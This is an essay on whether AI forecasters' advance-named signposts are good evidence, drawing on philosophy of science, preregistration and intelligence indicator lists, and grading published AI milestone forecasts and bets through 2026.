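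If AGI arrives by 2031, people who shortened their timelines after AlphaGo will have done better than the AI researchers in the survey Yudkowsky cited, whose shorter estimate was 44 years. But that would not prove that a Go champion is a reliable sign of AGI. Suppose that, on Yudkowsky's imagined thousand Earths, AGI follows a Go champion within fifteen years only 30% of the time. We would still have a 30% chance of living on an Earth where it does, so a single success can't rule out that the sign usually fails. Twenty successes on twenty Earths would be much better evidence. Even if the true rate were 86%, that would happen only about one time in twenty (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05), so the rate would probably be higher.

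The failure of the strict reading is equally limited as evidence. It disproves the claim that AGI always arrives within ten years of an AI Go champion, but AGI might still arrive that soon in 90% of possible histories, and ours might be one of the others.

Other games don't provide the missing cases. AGI didn't arrive within ten years of Deep Blue's victory, but Yudkowsky had never expected it to, because Deep Blue relied on a narrow method. Backgammon is a more awkward case for him. Like AlphaGo, TD-Gammon trained a neural network through self-play. It came very close to the world's best players in the early 1990s, and AGI had not arrived more than thirty years later. He could answer that researchers failed to repeat that success in other games, whereas by 2016 neural networks were succeeding at many different tasks. The distinction is reasonable, but anyone counting cases must then decide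 which ones resemble AlphaGo, and that decision depends on the theory they are trying to test.

AlphaGo was supposed to indicate when AGI would arrive, but it may also have changed that date. Hassabis says more than 200 million people watched the match. If the match drew money and talented people into AI, it helped bring AGI closer, and AGI might have taken longer to follow an equally strong program that played in private.

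## Is a signpost stronger evidence for having been named beforehand?

When Yudkowsky called AlphaGo a sign, he mentioned that he had already named it as one in private, presumably because he thought this made it stronger evidence. Naming an event in advance doesn't change how likely it is if AGI is near or if AGI is far off, so the likelihood ratio stays the same. But the probabilities in that ratio are guesses, and other people have to decide how far to trust the person who made them. A forecaster who named a sign beforehand can't have chosen it to fit the event, which is a reason to trust them more. That reason is much weaker if nobody else can see what other signs the forecaster named.

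### An old dispute about prediction

Philosophers of science say that a theory accommodates a fact if it was designed to fit that fact, and predicts the fact if it fits without having been designed to. They have argued since the 1840s about whether predicted facts are better evidence for a theory than accommodated ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell thought that a theory that foretold something surprising had to be true, because luck could not explain its success. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar" and that it was strange for scientific thinkers to make much of them.

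In 1921 John Maynard Keynes explained why prediction might seem impressive even if Mill was right. Someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the facts usually has some other reason to believe it, and that reason adds to the support the facts provide. A hypothesis made up to fit the facts often has no other support. Keynes thought that if a hypothesis was only a guess, proposing it before seeing the facts added nothing to its value. On this view, people assessing AlphaGo should ask how good the argument is that connects a learning Go program with AGI, regardless of whether someone first thought of it before or after the match.

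Colin Howson, a philosopher who agreed with Keynes, gave an example in which accommodation is plainly harmless. Suppose someone draws 1,000 tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and 300 are black. From these draws they hypothesize that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black, and the same draws support that hypothesis very well.

The date on which someone proposed a theory can also mislead. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it. Dellsén (2025) points out in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that people often count this explanation as a successful prediction, because Einstein apparently did not use Mercury's orbit to construct the theory. Most philosophers who still give prediction extra weight claim only that a successful prediction is a clue to some other merit, such as a reliable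 method, and that the clue is useful when people can't check for that merit directly.

### Coin tosses and overfitting

In *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, Maher (1988) imagined two people who each state the results of 100 tosses of a normal-looking coin. One watches 99 tosses, reads them back, and adds that the hundredth will be heads. The other writes down all 100 results before the first toss, ending with heads, and the first 99 come out as written. Both state the same sequence, and the first 99 tosses match it in both cases. But people told Maher that they would give the hundredth toss a chance of about one half of being heads in the first case and nearly one in the second.

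They reasoned that the second person must have some way of foreseeing the tosses. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about one in 6 × 10^29. Even if only one person in a trillion could foresee coin tosses, it would be far more likely that the second person had this ability than that they had guessed correctly by luck.

The philosopher Marc Lange replied by changing the example slightly, so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. It then hardly matters who predicted them, because anyone can see the pattern and continue it. Advance prediction is most informative when outsiders can't see why a forecaster would be right.

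Under Maher's argument, people get credit for foreseeing events, but naming a signpost doesn't require foreseeing the event. Yudkowsky named Go as a signpost but bet against AlphaGo, so its victory was no evidence that he was good at foreseeing AI progress. We can test his claim about what the victory meant only by seeing when AGI arrives.

A different defence of prediction applies better to signposts. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting, which means fitting a theory to the accidents in the data as well as to the real pattern. Measurements always contain some error. A curve with enough bends can pass through every point on a graph, but it will usually predict the next point badly. One formula for choosing between curves, due to the statistician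 Akaike, is

score = log-likelihood − k,

where the log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits and k is the number of adjustable quantities in it. Suppose that a straight line with two adjustable quantities has a log-likelihood of −20, and a wavy curve with eight has −17. The line scores −22 and the curve −25, so the line should predict better, although it fits the existing points less well.

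Hitchcock and Sober compare two imaginary scientists. Penny forms a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie fits her theory to all the data. Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, but it adds nothing for people who can examine both theories and calculate their scores.

People who explain the meaning of AlphaGo afterwards are in Annie's position. They can decide which games count, how good the human opponent must be, which trend the program has to beat and which methods are general. They can exclude Deep Blue because its method was narrow, and TD-Gammon because nobody could repeat its success in other games. Each exclusion is reasonable, but a rule with so many adjustments can fit a handful of historical cases whether or not it is true. Akaike found a formula for scoring curves, but nobody has one for scoring rules like this. A forecaster who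 wrote the rule down in 2010 would at least have shown that AlphaGo did not influence it.

### What preregistration has achieved

Scientists have tested advance naming on a large scale through preregistration, in which researchers file their hypotheses and planned analysis in a public archive before they collect data. In *Preregistration and Predictivism*, Choi describes how the practice spread after psychologists tried to repeat the studies in 100 published papers and succeeded with fewer than half.

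Preregistration is meant to prevent two habits. One is p-hacking, in which researchers try one analysis after another until a result passes the usual test of statistical significance. The other is finding a pattern in the data and then writing as if it had been expected. Both habits present accommodation as prediction. In an early example, a study compared many features of infants' upbringing, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance.

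Preregistration can't prevent much if researchers don't follow their plans. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) checked 27 preregistered studies in a leading psychology journal and found that only two had followed their plans completely. In nine, the researchers disclosed none of their changes. Choi also cites an estimate that close to half of the plans in one large archive never led to a publication, often because the researchers had found no clear positive result. Researchers can even file a plan after they know the results.

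Keeping to a plan doesn't make it a good one, either. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* warns that a strict reading of preregistration can lock researchers into a faulty analysis.

The evidence on whether preregistration works is mixed. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that were not. If preregistration prevented p-hacking, the preregistered studies should have reported fewer positive results, but they did not. They did have larger samples, and in more of them the researchers had calculated the necessary sample size in advance. Writing a plan may have made the researchers think harder, though careful researchers may also be more likely to preregister.

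The difference is much larger for a stricter version, the registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever it finds. An earlier comparison cited by van den Akker and colleagues found positive results in 44% of registered reports and 96% of ordinary studies. The two groups may have tested different kinds of hypotheses. But if registered reports had no effect on how researchers selected their results, more than 90% of the hypotheses in ordinary studies would have to be true and the studies would have to detect true ones more than 90% of the time, neither of which is plausible.

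Filing a list of signposts in advance achieves little unless someone later compares it with what happened and gives the signs that did not appear as much prominence in the report as those that did.

### Ten private signs

Suppose a forecaster has told a friend about ten signs. Each independently has a 10% chance of happening in the next five years, whether AGI is near or far off, so none of them is evidence about timing. The chance that none happens is 0.9^10, or 35%, which leaves a 65% chance that at least one does. If one does, the forecaster can truthfully announce that a sign they had named in private has happened.

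People can mislead without being dishonest, since they easily remember a sign that appeared and forget nine that did not. In Choi's example of a true but partial record, a researcher plans 35 coin tosses and gets an irregular mixture of heads and tails, but reports only 20 of them, which alternate perfectly. Readers can discover the problem only if they know that 35 tosses were planned.

If the forecaster had published all ten signs, readers would have seen that one had happened, which is the average number expected by chance. They would also have had a reason to doubt that these events were signs at all.

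Publishing the whole list matters even when the signs are good. Suppose each sign has a 20% chance of happening within the five years if AGI is near and a 10% chance if it is not, and the signs are conditionally independent. The table shows what a reader who starts with a 30% chance that AGI is near should conclude at the end of the period.

| What the reader knows | Likelihood ratio | New forecast |
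|---|---|---|
| The forecaster named one sign, and it happened | 2.00 | 46% |
| At least one of ten signs happened | 1.37 | 37% |
| None of the ten happened | 0.31 | 12% |
| Exactly one of the ten happened | 0.69 | 23% |
| Exactly two of the ten happened | 1.56 | 40% |
| Exactly three of the ten happened | 3.51 | 60% |

A reader who hears only about the sign that happened, and thinks it was the only one, moves from 30% to 46%. A reader who sees the whole list should move down to 23%, because with AGI near, two of the ten signs should have appeared on average. The calculation for exactly one sign is

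(0.2/0.1) × (0.8/0.9)^9 = 0.69,

where the second part comes from the nine signs that did not appear. Real signs overlap, so both the hits and the misses would count for less than this. The misses also depend on the deadline. If the forecaster had set none, all nine missing signs could still be on their way.

### What can outsiders credit?

Yudkowsky's Go sign resembles the second row of the table. Outsiders know that something he had named happened, but not how many other things he had named. Using the same invented probabilities, their estimate should rise from 30% to 44% if they think he had three signs in mind, and to 37% if they think he had ten. It should not change if they think his signs were equally likely whether AGI was near or far off.

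Readers can give full credit to the parts of Yudkowsky's case that don't depend on his memory. Anyone could read DeepMind's description of AlphaGo to judge how general its methods were, and compare its rating with the trend. Keynes would have said that this is all the evidence there is. An expert who understands both neural networks and Go programs well may learn little from the fact that Yudkowsky named the sign in advance.

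For most readers, who are not experts, his word is some evidence. The people he had spoken to could have contradicted him, and the sign he described was specific enough to exclude a Go champion built like Deep Blue. But memory tends to adjust old opinions to fit later events. He may have said something vaguer in private, such as that Go would be worth watching, and sincerely remembered it as a sign about neural networks and trends.

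Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, describe a scientist who secretly collects evidence, adjusts her theory to fit it, and then publicly predicts that the evidence will turn up. Most people would call this dishonest, which suggests that they give real predictions extra credit. Nobody has shown that Yudkowsky did this. But if a forecaster kept a sign private, outsiders can't distinguish an honest forecaster from this scientist or from someone with a poor memory, so they can't give the honest one full credit.

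A dated email to a colleague would have proved what Yudkowsky said and when, but not how many other signs he had described to other people. Only a public list that he presented as complete could have shown that, and it would also have let readers object to the Go sign before it appeared. Such a record would have added nothing to what Yudkowsky himself could learn from AlphaGo, if he remembered his earlier views correctly.

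A public date isn't enough to make a sign useful, though. Yudkowsky's programming sign had one, but it had no measure or deadline.

### What does a fixed list cost?

A list of signposts can leave out the events that matter most, because people choose from what they can imagine, and the most important advances are often the hardest to imagine. Someone who wrote a list in 2015 would probably have included games, driving and conversation, and could easily have missed the work on translation that produced the transformer.

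Forecasters can reduce this problem by describing abilities instead of techniques. A signpost such as "one system learns ten unrelated office jobs" would cover advances that nobody had thought of. Forecasters can also count important events that were not on the list, but they should be more suspicious of their own explanations of them. Psychologists have a similar rule that a pattern they find while exploring their data is provisional until they have tested it on new data. Forecasters have only one history to work with, but they can add a newly discovered sign to the list, with the date, and see whether related signs follow.

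Publishing a list may also lead researchers to work on the listed tasks, as speakers at the 2017 panel may have feared DeepMind would. Suppose a sign has a 20% chance of happening if AGI is near and a 10% chance if it is not. Now suppose that listing it inspires a special effort that has a 30% chance of success in either case. The chances rise to 44% and 37%:

AGI near: 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44
AGI far off: 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37.

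The likelihood ratio falls from 2 to 1.19, so a forecaster who starts at 30% should rise to only 34% when the sign appears, instead of 46%.

This objection has no complete answer. A forecaster can choose tasks so broad that any effort to pass them would be real progress towards AGI, but AI may not pass such tasks until AGI is very close. Keeping the signs secret avoids the problem but brings back all the difficulties of private signs. For many tasks, naming them publicly does little harm, because a list by an obscure forecaster won't redirect a large company, and companies already work hard on anything valuable.

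Forecasters also have incentives. Dellsén argues that accommodation has one advantage over prediction, because a scientist who fits a theory to existing data had no reason to fake the data to support that theory, while one who has already made a prediction might be tempted to. Forecasters could not have faked AlphaGo's victory, but someone who has staked a reputation on a loosely worded signpost has a motive to announce that it has appeared, so it helps if somebody else judges whether it has.

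### What intelligence analysts learned from lists

Military intelligence services have used lists of signs for much longer than AI forecasters have. Their analysts write down the steps an enemy would probably take before attacking, such as cancelling leave or moving ammunition forward, and call these warning indicators. They do this in quiet periods so that in a crisis they know what to look for and notice if an expected sign is missing.

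Israel's failure to foresee the 1973 war shows how a fixed idea of what to wait for can make people dismiss other evidence. Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. In early October both countries massed troops at the front, and Soviet advisers' families suddenly left. Egypt still lacked those aircraft, so analysts explained its troop movements as an exercise and on 5 October still considered war unlikely. Egypt and Syria attacked the next day.

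A Soviet programme of the 1980s went wrong in the opposite direction. The KGB feared a surprise nuclear attack and sent its officers abroad a list of indicators to watch. In London, these included the number of lighted windows at government offices late at night and the price paid to blood donors, although British donors were not paid. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They reported alarming signs anyway, because Moscow had asked for them, and their reports added to Moscow's fears.

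The KGB's use of its list had two faults that an AI forecaster could repeat. Some of the indicators were common in peacetime, so seeing them was little evidence of war, and the people collecting the reports knew which answer their superiors wanted. A forecaster can check for the first fault by estimating how often each sign would appear if AGI were still far off.

Cynthia Grabo, who spent decades as a warning analyst in US intelligence, valued indicator lists but did not think analysts could produce a warning by adding up the items. An enemy may take many of the listed steps as a bluff, or attack after taking only a few. Analysts still have to judge what all the evidence means together, including evidence nobody thought to list.

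## How have published lists of AI milestones fared?

Forecasters have published enough lists of AI milestones since 2016 to compare them with what happened. AI passed the hardest mathematical items decades earlier than researchers expected, but in August 2026 it was still far from able to organise a wedding. Many items are hard to settle, usually because of their wording. Several forecasters who scored their own lists found that AI had progressed faster than they predicted, but few changed their timelines because AI had passed a particular item.

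### Etzioni's four canaries

In February 2020 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, proposed four warning signs of human-level AI. He called them canaries, after the birds miners used to detect gas. The canaries were AI that formulates its own learning problems, cars that drive themselves as well as people do, AI doctors, and programs that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic. He left out Go because he thought people did most of the work there, by framing the problem and designing the solution. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a critical forum post, reprints his article in full.

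Etzioni set no deadline. He wanted to show people when to start worrying, and he thought worrying earlier would distract them from problems such as AI's effect on jobs. He wrote that once a canary died, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do.

Conversation was the first of Etzioni's canaries that AI achieved. Etzioni had tried a version of the trophy and suitcase sentence on Amazon's assistant Alexa, which could not answer. But Alexa was a consumer product, not the best AI of the day, and research programs had scored 90% on such sentences three months earlier. In Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?*, an interview from October 2020, he discussed the limitations of OpenAI's new language model and a better version of the Turing test. By late 2026, AI's ability to hold a substantive conversation was no longer in serious doubt.

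Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, though not everywhere that people can drive, and no AI does all of a doctor's job. Whether any AI formulates its own learning problems is harder to judge. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, a notoriously difficult dungeon game, on its third attempt. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) explains that the model wrote all the software it used to play. Etzioni's own example was a teenager who wants to be independent, decides to learn to drive, and then works out what to practise. GPT-6 Astra did only the later parts of this process, because Kenny had chosen the goal.

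The forum post's author agreed that most of these signs would mean human-level AI was close, and so thought it naive to expect ample time afterwards to prepare, which might take many years. The objection is sound, because a sign that appears later is stronger evidence that AGI is near but leaves less time to prepare. If we date the conversation canary's death to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and AGI arrives in 2027 or 2028 as some forecasters expect, the canary will have given five or six years' warning.

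Etzioni chose his canaries by intuition. *Artificial Canaries* was the first attempt to set out in detail how to choose them.

### What AI researchers expected

The research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 when each of the same 32 tasks would become feasible for AI. The group counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not any laboratory wants to.

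Three of the tasks concern Go and Atari. One is to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played, about 50,000. Another is to beat human novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of practice. The third is to outperform professional testers at every Atari game without game-specific knowledge. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives the median forecasts from 2016 as mid-2024 for the Go task, 2021 for beating the Atari novices and 2026 for outperforming the testers.

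Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, considered whether the success of DeepMind's Agent57 that March had settled the last item. Agent57 had played only 57 of several hundred games, but researchers had picked 50 of the 57 roughly at random, so it could probably have learned the others. The testers were not top players, but the question did not require them to be. Grace concluded that the task was more likely than not feasible, six years before the median date.

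*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) also counted the item as achieved, but it combined the 2016 answers differently and got a median of late 2033, which would make Agent57 more than thirteen years early. But Asterisk describes the task as beating "the best human Atari players" and lists it as not yet done. Only about 20 researchers had answered each version of the question, so the median was rough.

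Zhang and colleagues also checked the 2016 survey as a whole. The answers implied that AI would pass about four milestones by January 2022. It had clearly passed two, Atari and a form of poker. The answers were consistent with anything from one to seven, so the shortfall didn't show that researchers had been too optimistic.

The Go item shows why "feasible" is hard to score. AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games. Once programs could beat every human player, laboratories had little reason to train one on only 50,000 games, so the lack of such a program is weak evidence that nobody could build it. The 20-minute Atari item has a similar problem, although researchers have kept working on fast learning in those games. In 2023 researchers still gave each of the three tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years, which is consistent with the tasks already being feasible by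 then.

The largest errors were in mathematics. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. They expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems that top journals would publish, and 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the median forecast for the second milestone was later, about 2054, in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, 28 years before that date, and the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November. The survey item requires the AI to work without further human input, so the Riemann proof, which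 a mathematician produced together with Claude, may not strictly qualify, but that doesn't change the size of the error.

The surveys also show that the milestones had little effect on researchers' timelines. The table gives the median forecast date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, a standard close to AGI.

| Survey | Median date |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
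| 2022 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2047 |

In the six years after the first survey, AI mastered Atari and poker and learned to write simple programs, and researchers' forecast date for AGI moved by one year. Over the next year it moved thirteen years earlier, while the dates for the 32 individual tasks moved only 1.0 years earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Researchers were evidently not basing their AGI date on the milestones. ChatGPT and GPT-4, neither of which was on the list, came out between the last two surveys and are a more likely cause of the shift.

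### Metaculus and Montezuma's Revenge

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked Metaculus forecasters to predict when a single system would be able to do four things. It must pass a particular version of the Turing test, score at least 90% on a set of Winograd schemas, and match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. It must also learn Montezuma's Revenge, the Atari game that DQN failed at, well enough to explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play.

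Each test looked hard in January 2020, and the question combined them to rule out narrow methods. The exam and the Winograd schemas later became easy for language models, but the question was still open in the second half of 2026. The median forecast changed as follows.

| Date of forecast | Median date for weakly general AI |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | 2026 |
| September 2025 | April 2027 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 |
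| June 2026 | June 2028 |
| Later in 2026 | September 2027 |

The expected date therefore got later over about a year and a half in which AI improved enormously. The details of the question explain much of this. At 60 frames a second, 100 hours of Montezuma's Revenge is 21.6 million frames. The faster version of Agent57 needed about 18 times as many, 390 million, to master its set of games, and it couldn't take an exam. Language models can, but there is little commercial reason to train one on a 1984 video game. The question also requires that the system's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. Data drawn from much of the internet almost certainly includes more, and companies rarely disclose what is in their training data.

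*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, an account of testing an OpenAI agent on games, argues that AI had met the question's criteria "in spirit" in 2020, when GPT-3 and Agent57 appeared. That is too generous, because the point was for one system to do everything. But forecasters now have to predict both how capable AI will be and whether anyone will run the question's odd combination of tests.

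Metaculus's forecast for fully general AI changed more sensibly. In October 2025 the median was June 2033, and it later moved to November 2030. That is a shift of more than two and a half years, while the date for weakly general AI moved by about six weeks.

In *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (Anthony, 2017), 90 people considered the game on its own, and their final estimate was June 2019. Agent57 passed the human baseline less than a year after that date, so they did well. The trouble came from making the game one part of a definition of general AI.

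### Two bets between named opponents

Christiano and Yudkowsky's disagreement about the Mathematical Olympiad had a much clearer result. Christiano had given AI an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky had given it at least 16%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores well-known predictions, counts the forecast as settled by Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think, which scored 35 out of 42.

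Yudkowsky had given a gold medal at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result favours his view of AI progress over Christiano's by a factor of at least two. Both thought a gold medal unlikely, so the result doesn't show that either is good at forecasting AI's progress in mathematics.

Even this forecast could have led to an argument. On a related prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, people debated whether a model built after the contest would count if it solved the 2025 problems without having seen them. Yudkowsky had spoken of the "technical capability" existing by the end of 2025, which left that question open. Nobody had to settle it because AI reached the standard during the contest season.

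The other bet is still open. In December 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticising claims about AI, made it with Miles Brundage, the researcher who had analysed AlphaGo in 2016 and who had since worked at OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Seven of them are things that many competent people can do or learn:

- follow a new film
- answer questions about a new novel
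- write accurate short biographies
- learn the basics of a new video game within hours
- write legal briefs without inventing cases
- produce 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

The other three are to write books that deserve a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays that deserve an Oscar, and make discoveries that deserve a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human help.

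Because there are only seven ordinary tasks, Brundage can't win unless AI also does at least one of the three prize-level ones. Computer-checked proofs of famous theorems suggest that the last ordinary task is within reach, and recent results in games and programming also help him. The bet may therefore depend on whether judges accept something like the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a Nobel-level discovery, even though there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics and a mathematician took part. Marcus and Brundage chose tasks that cover much more of human ability than a contest medal does, but reasonable judges could disagree about whether AI has met the criteria.

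### Cotra's ten predictions for 2026

The most useful list for judging the practice is by Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do. It is short, every item has a deadline and a probability, and she scored it in public. In her January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, she named two tasks in each of five areas, one she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. The table gives her verdicts as of 13 August.

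| Area | 80% task | Verdict | 20% task | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from a paragraph | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
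| Designing games | Make a simple story game with two hours of play | Probably done | Make one as good as the games she admires | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | Done "in spirit" |

If Cotra's probabilities were right, AI should reach about five of the ten milestones by the end of the year (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2), or about three by mid-August if progress were even. By then it had reached between two and four, depending on how one counts the doubtful cases, so the total alone doesn't show that AI was ahead of her forecast. Cotra also considered how easily AI had reached those milestones and how close it was to the rest, and estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

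Cotra used two AI models, Fable and Sol, for much of the scoring. Their answers differed on whether AI had organised a child's birthday party. Fable's answer was that it probably had, without anybody documenting it, and Sol's was that it probably had not. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer but called the item unclear, partly because setting up an AI to organise a child's party might cost more than anyone would want to spend on one.

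**Pokémon.** Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps spread over several months. In June, Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which Cotra thought was not far from what a ten-year-old would need. She argued that the fairest comparison is the amount of computing each uses. She put a child's brain at about 10^15 operations a second, so 50 hours of play is

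180,000 seconds × 10^15 = 1.8 × 10^20 operations.

A leading model uses perhaps 4 × 10^11 operations for each token (a word or piece of a word), so it would have to process 450 million tokens to use as much computing as the child. Cotra concluded that the model was significantly more efficient at learning the game. But estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain, and the internet has many Pokémon guides, so the model had probably learned a great deal about the game before it started playing.

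**Slay the Spire 2.** Cotra chose this game to avoid that problem. The player fights their way up a tower while building a deck of cards. The sequel was not yet out in January, so models could not have memorised advice about it. Her rules also excluded special training and software designed for the game. By August one project had won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one, even though its software was highly tailored to the game. Cotra thought a top player would do far better after 50 hours. Epoch AI had got a model to win the original game, but still far less reliably than the best players.

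In her January post, she required a win rate comparable to a top player's. In her August post, she compared the AI with a top player who had only 50 hours of practice, which is a lower bar. AI met neither, but if the result had fallen between the two, whether it counted would have depended on which wording was used.

Language models have won harder-looking games since then. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, put four agents into a newly generated Minecraft world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. The agents divided the work themselves, wrote 2,783 programs, died 605 times and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes. But people have written about both Minecraft and NetHack for years, and GPT-6 Astra could even read NetHack's source code while playing.

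ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* is better evidence of fast learning, because the games in that test are unfamiliar. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Its score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when the surrounding software preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Cotra's condition requires that software to be generic, so two people who disagreed about what counts as generic could score the same model very differently.

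**Mathematics.** Several AI systems scored a perfect 42 at the July 2026 Olympiad, which settled the 80% item. The 20% item was less clear. In the preceding months, AI agents had answered more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that proof-checking software verified. Cotra was ready to count the item as done until several people objected that AI could not explain its results well enough to write a publishable paper. She had mainly had the mathematics in mind when she wrote "paper", but she acknowledged that AI agents still wrote so badly that they might not meet the literal wording by the end of the year.

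Cotra had no doubt that the wedding-planning milestone was still unmet. A wedding planner has to find a venue, negotiate with caterers and photographers, keep a seating chart and stay within a budget. Companies would profit from an AI that could do all this, and she was sure she would have heard of the first wedding planned that way. She thought poor reliability and judgement would hurt an AI badly in a real project of this size. No single step is as hard as an Olympiad problem, but there are hundreds of steps, and trying again can't undo a mistake such as booking the wrong date.

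### Why Cotra did not raise her odds

The January list also included four extreme outcomes for 2026. Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would come close to fully automating AI research, 5% that AI would outperform the best human expert in every field, 2.5% that AI could survive and grow without people, and 0.5% that people would permanently lose control of it.

In her August post on Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that she didn't necessarily think she should mechanically raise these numbers because the lesser milestones were arriving early. Her main reason was that she had picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI. She added that people whose views she respected had told her in January that the predictions were probably too bullish. Presumably she meant that her odds for the extreme outcomes might have been too high to begin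 with.

A hypothetical example shows how much easy specification could distort a forecast. Suppose 40% of a job consists of tasks that anyone could specify in a sentence, and AI can do 90% of those but only 20% of the rest. AI can then do 48% of the job (0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 20%). A forecaster who lists only the easily specified tasks will see AI pass nine out of ten and may conclude that the job is nearly automated.

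Her earlier forecasts were another reason for caution. A year before, she had predicted AI's scores on several benchmarks for the end of 2025, and nearly all of her predictions were too high. She had also expected the combined annualised revenue of leading AI companies to reach about $17 billion, but it reached about $30.5 billion. In 2026 she underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, so someone who had lowered all their forecasts to correct for the 2025 benchmark errors would have done worse on mathematics.

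Cotra did not treat her list as reassuring either, writing that nothing so far in 2026 had ruled out an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) before the end of the year.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how AI might go from unreliable assistants to superintelligence by the end of 2027. It makes many numerical predictions for specific dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February, they found that progress on the measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July, with more data, they raised the figure to about 75%. They judged that most of the predictions without numbers were on pace, including the prediction that AI agents would appear in 2025 but struggle to find many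 users outside programming.

Individual predictions varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo also rated the speed-up of AI research as behind the scenario's pace, mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025.

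Some of the grades depend on the graders' choices. The length of coding task that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the predicted pace when compared with the forecasters' actual model, but only 0.66 times when compared with their published graph, which contained an error. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories raised the February figure from 65% to 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, but they published all the predictions and outcomes in a spreadsheet, so readers can check such choices.

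Their result would push back the scenario's dates. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they got mid-2028 to mid-2030. They treated this as one forecasting method among several.

### Todd's scores

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. In October 2026 he compared his and other people's forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress. Several forecasts for the end of 2026 had failed well before then.

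| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
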